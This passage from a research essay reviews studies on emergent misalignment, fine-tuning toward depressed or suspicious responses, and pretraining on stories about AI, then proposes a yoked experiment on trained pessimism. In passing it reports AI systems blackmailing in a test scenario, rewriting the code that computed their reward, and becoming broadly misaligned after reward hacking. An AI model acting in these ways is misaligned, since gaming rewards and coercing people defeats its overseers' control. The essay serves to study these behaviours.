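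Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated such patterns. They found many texts about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these texts mostly made the models incoherent. Question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material were more effective at causing misalignment. They made up to 10.4 per cent of one model's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0 per cent for pairs based on random documents. One interpretation Vetter and colleagues offer is that fine-tuning attaches a character the model already knows to the assistant role.

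Something similar could happen to a model whose efforts go unrewarded. Training might strengthen its imitation of a discouraged character from fiction, and the model would then seem pessimistic about almost everything without having estimated how much control it had. The studies of emergent misalignment provide no direct evidence on this, because they looked for malice. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so they would not have counted polite predictions of failure, even if a model made them about every task.

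Two models with the same overall rate of misaligned behaviour may misbehave in entirely different ways, so *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds separately. Research on pessimism would likewise need separate measures of expectations about control, reward and partners.

Emergent misalignment persists across conversations because it is in the model's weights, but further training can remove it. Wang and colleagues removed it from a model trained on insecure code by training that model further on about 200 harmless examples.

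### Training a model to choose gloomy answers

The closest experiment to trained pessimism is in Milano and Marocco's *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026). They wrote 1,000 everyday situations, each with four possible responses, and fine-tuned models to choose a depressed response. For example, the depressed response to a party invitation is to stay at home because "I would only bring everyone down." They used another 1,000 situations to train models to choose suspicious responses, such as deciding that a neighbour who glances at the house is spying. The models answered only with a number from 1 to 4.

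The training changed how the models completed unrelated sentences. After "I feel", a Llama model trained on healthy choices most often continued with "grateful", while the one trained on depressed choices favoured "tired", "sad" and "nothing". Milano and Marocco also gave the models questionnaires for depression and paranoia. The table shows the average probability that Qwen models gave to answers indicating symptoms:

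| Responses the model learned to choose | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 13 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Depressed | 88 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Suspicious | 23 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Negative in general | 82 per cent | 66 per cent |
| Random | 32 per cent | 36 per cent |

Suspicion had a fairly specific effect, but the depression result is less specific because a general preference for negative answers raised that score almost as much. Answers to the depression questionnaire were also numbers from 1 to 4, as in the training, so practice at picking the gloomiest option could explain part of the increase. The sentence completions avoid that problem, although the models had seen plenty of gloomy language in training.

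Milano and Marocco mention that a pessimistic prior about control is one way to model depression, but they did not measure one. Their models never took an action that could succeed or fail, so nobody could see whether pessimism reduced their rewards. The training also relied on descriptions, since the options spelled out how a depressed or suspicious person thinks. An untrained Qwen model told to act paranoid kept adding reminders that it was an AI, whereas the fine-tuned models did not. That shows a difference between training and an instruction to play a role, but not what an untrained model would do after reading the 1,000 examples. Milano and Marocco leave open how long the change would last and whether further training could reverse it.

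Training can also make a model's tone less gloomy across many tasks. Soligo and colleagues' training to calm Gemma used only number puzzles, but the model also showed less frustration in every other kind of conversation they tested, including ones about text questions. Training it only to reproduce calm replies did not work.

### Stories about AI in the training text

Training text also includes a great deal about AI itself, much of it about machines that deceive or attack people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects behaviour by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that differed only in its content about AI. They then gave each model a choice between a well-behaved and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. They had added training documents about AIs in similar situations for only some of these scenarios.

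| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios with added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Most of it removed | 31 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9 per cent | 6 per cent |

Good examples had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while the extra bad examples had a small effect that did not. Tice and colleagues then trained all the models to follow instructions and give preferred answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one after this training. Bad examples did lasting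 harm only in some versions where the researchers added them late in initial training.

The effects faded in a larger test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used some of the same documents to train a model about the size of o4-mini, then trained it to reason by rewarding correct work. Small differences remained on scenarios like those in the documents. In more realistic conversations, good and bad examples usually had similar effects, and when the model acted as an agent, neither changed the average result.

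In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had more success. They trained Claude models on documents about the company's written principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs. Together, these cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65 to 19 per cent. About 12,000 of the stories showed AI characters with good "mental health", who managed self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether that content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked. The benefits of the documents about principles lasted through reward training, but the rewards also encouraged harmless behaviour, so they did not conflict with what the model had read.

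*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether later training could override what models had learned from documents. The models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world, and were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair charter even when it is more expensive. When the later training examples were consistent with both following the charter and seeking profit, a model followed the charter in 90 per cent of the cases where the two conflicted. When 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13 per cent. Both versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally often, which shows that a model's choices can reverse while its statements stay about the same.

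Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap. Their documents presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a grader) as acceptable. The models came to approve of it but still became broadly misaligned once reward training taught them to do it. Giving them the same message in the prompt during reward training prevented the misalignment.

These experiments measured misconduct and stated values, not whether a model expected effort or cooperation to bring good results. Misconduct does not imply pessimism, since an AI that schemes in a story is often very confident that its actions will work. A more relevant experiment would add stories to the training data about AI agents that try, fail and stop trying, and then test whether the model passes up attempts worth making.

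### Three criteria and an audit

Schulz and Scheuber propose three criteria for claiming that a machine's state corresponds to a human psychological process. The first is causal and requires the comparison with an identical copy described earlier. The second requires ruling out other explanations, including imitation, a strengthened character, general damage to the model and a questionnaire that measures nothing in a machine. The third requires a result that one theory of the human process predicts and its rivals do not. Their standard for the third criterion is the experiment in which silencing the prefrontal cortex in rats distinguished between two accounts of helplessness, after decades of behavioural results had failed to do so.

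None of the 43 studies in the audit met all three criteria, and none fully met the second. In thirteen studies, the data supported one of the other explanations, usually because a description or a change of wording alone reproduced at least part of the effect. No study of a machine trained on text ruled out imitation by testing for it. This problem did not apply to nine states, because the agent had never learned from text or because every condition used the same input and only the model's internals differed. Three studies compared a named theory with its rivals, but none was conclusive.

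Only two studies produced a state in a language model through consequences alone. In one, Denison and colleagues rewarded models on tasks they could cheat at, and the models occasionally went on to rewrite a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward. In the other, Schulz's own yoked experiment, models later learned faster if they had first had control over outcomes. Shahid's trap study also used consequences, but its agents had no language.

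Schulz therefore helped judge Schulz's own work, though the audit still lists the effect reported in that work as untested against imitation. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, coded the studies separately and agreed on how 41 of the 43 had produced their states. They agreed less often on the second criterion, which requires more judgement. Their agreement is limited evidence of accuracy because both applied the same written rules. The broad finding is more reliable than the exact counts, because a reader can easily check whether a study included a forecast or a told copy.

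### What a told copy can show

A forecaster can read a prompt but not a model's weights, so for a state produced by training, Schulz and Scheuber recommend comparing the trained copy with an untrained "told copy", which has the training history as text in its context throughout the test. If the told copy changes in the same way as the trained copy, the experiment can't separate the effects of training from those of reading about it. If the told copy doesn't change, training did something that the description could not, provided that the told copy can use such descriptions. A small model may fail to understand a long record, so the researcher first has to check on another task that it can.

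The wording of the record also matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that harmful answers in a prompt made some models broadly misaligned when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue. The same answers had much less effect when presented as evidence to consult. A researcher should therefore present the record to one told copy as its own earlier play and to another as a report about a different agent.

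If a copy that read about 300 games became as pessimistic as a copy that played them, that would not prove imitation. When no action made a difference in any of those games, the copy that read about them has good evidence that its actions may not matter in the next one either, and could sensibly form the same expectation.

### An experiment on trained pessimism

An experiment with identical copies of a language model would test for a lasting pessimistic expectation. The copies are trained under the four conditions proposed earlier, with or without control and with plentiful or scarce reward. Each copy plays 300 short games, all worded differently, in which a signal shows whether pressing or holding back is correct. Each response is correct half the time, so training favours neither. Copies with control are rewarded for 80 per cent of correct responses when reward is plentiful and 20 per cent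 when it is scarce. Copies without control are yoked to them, receiving the same rewards regardless of their own responses. A reference copy sees the same games but does not learn from rewards.

In Schulz's experiment, pressing carried a charge during training. Here it carries one only in the later test, so the yoked copies do not learn a correct habit of inaction during training.

Reward training alone may not teach the copies how often rewards arrive. Before each trial, they should therefore estimate the chance of a reward if they press and if they hold back, and training should reward accurate estimates. The reference copy can practise estimating something unrelated. Another set of copies should make no estimates, in case estimating itself causes the effect.

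The test begins in a new conversation, with no notes or stored training data. The tasks are new as well, such as booking a room or repairing a machine. For every copy, acting now brings a reward of 1 on 80 per cent of attempts, and not acting brings nothing. The researcher varies the charge for acting and, before any outcome is known, records both what each copy predicts and what it does. If a copy's expectations carried over completely, the results would be:

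| Training | Predicted chance of reward if it acts | If it does not act | Highest charge worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, plentiful reward | 80 per cent | 0 per cent | 0.8 |
| Control, scarce reward | 20 per cent | 0 per cent | 0.2 |
| No control, plentiful reward | 80 per cent | 80 per cent | 0 |
| No control, scarce reward | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 0 |

With a charge of 0.1, the copy that had control but scarce reward should act, while the copy that had plentiful reward but no control should refuse, even though it expects rewards four times as often. That refusal would also be hard to explain as imitation of a defeated fictional character, because such a character would presumably expect things to go badly.

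Untrained copies of the model would read the history of each group. To test further whether the trained copies are playing a discouraged character, the researcher could ask an untrained copy to play one, and could remove the matching activity pattern from the trained copies. The researcher could also ask about events that no action could affect, such as whether a stranger's train will be late, to see whether the pessimism extends beyond the model's own actions.

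The researcher would also use the same games, written as symbols, to train a network that has never learned language. If this network showed the same pattern, outcomes alone would be enough to produce the expectation, since it has learned no characters or stories. If it did not, the reason might be that it failed to recognise the new task as similar. The researcher should therefore check that the network can transfer something useful between tasks, such as the meaning of the signal.

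| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Expectation of low control | Both yoked copies predict the same chance of reward whether or not they act, and pay less to act than the reference copy |
| Expectation of low reward | Both copies with scarce reward predict fewer rewards than the reference copy, even the one that had control |
| Habit of inaction | A copy predicts that acting will pay but does not act, even without a charge |
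| Reduced ability to learn | A copy learns an unrelated task slowly when given the right answers |
| Effect of reading alone | Told copies make the same predictions and choices as trained ones |
| Strengthened character | Gloom extends to unrelated events, and removing the character's activity pattern ends it |
| Benefit from control, with no harm from its absence | Yoked copies match the reference copy, and copies with control do better |

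More than one of these could be true at once. To test whether predicting failure causes inaction, the researcher could find the activity that tracks the difference between a copy's two predictions and increase it in the passive copies. Copies that were passive because they expected to fail should begin to act, while those that were passive only out of habit should remain passive.

Finally, the researcher should test how hard the pessimism is to remove. Some copies of the model would make a series of forced attempts that succeed, and others would train on a few hundred ordinary examples unrelated to the games. If 200 such examples removed the pessimism, as they did with emergent misalignment, it would outlast a conversation but probably not the further training that most models receive before release.
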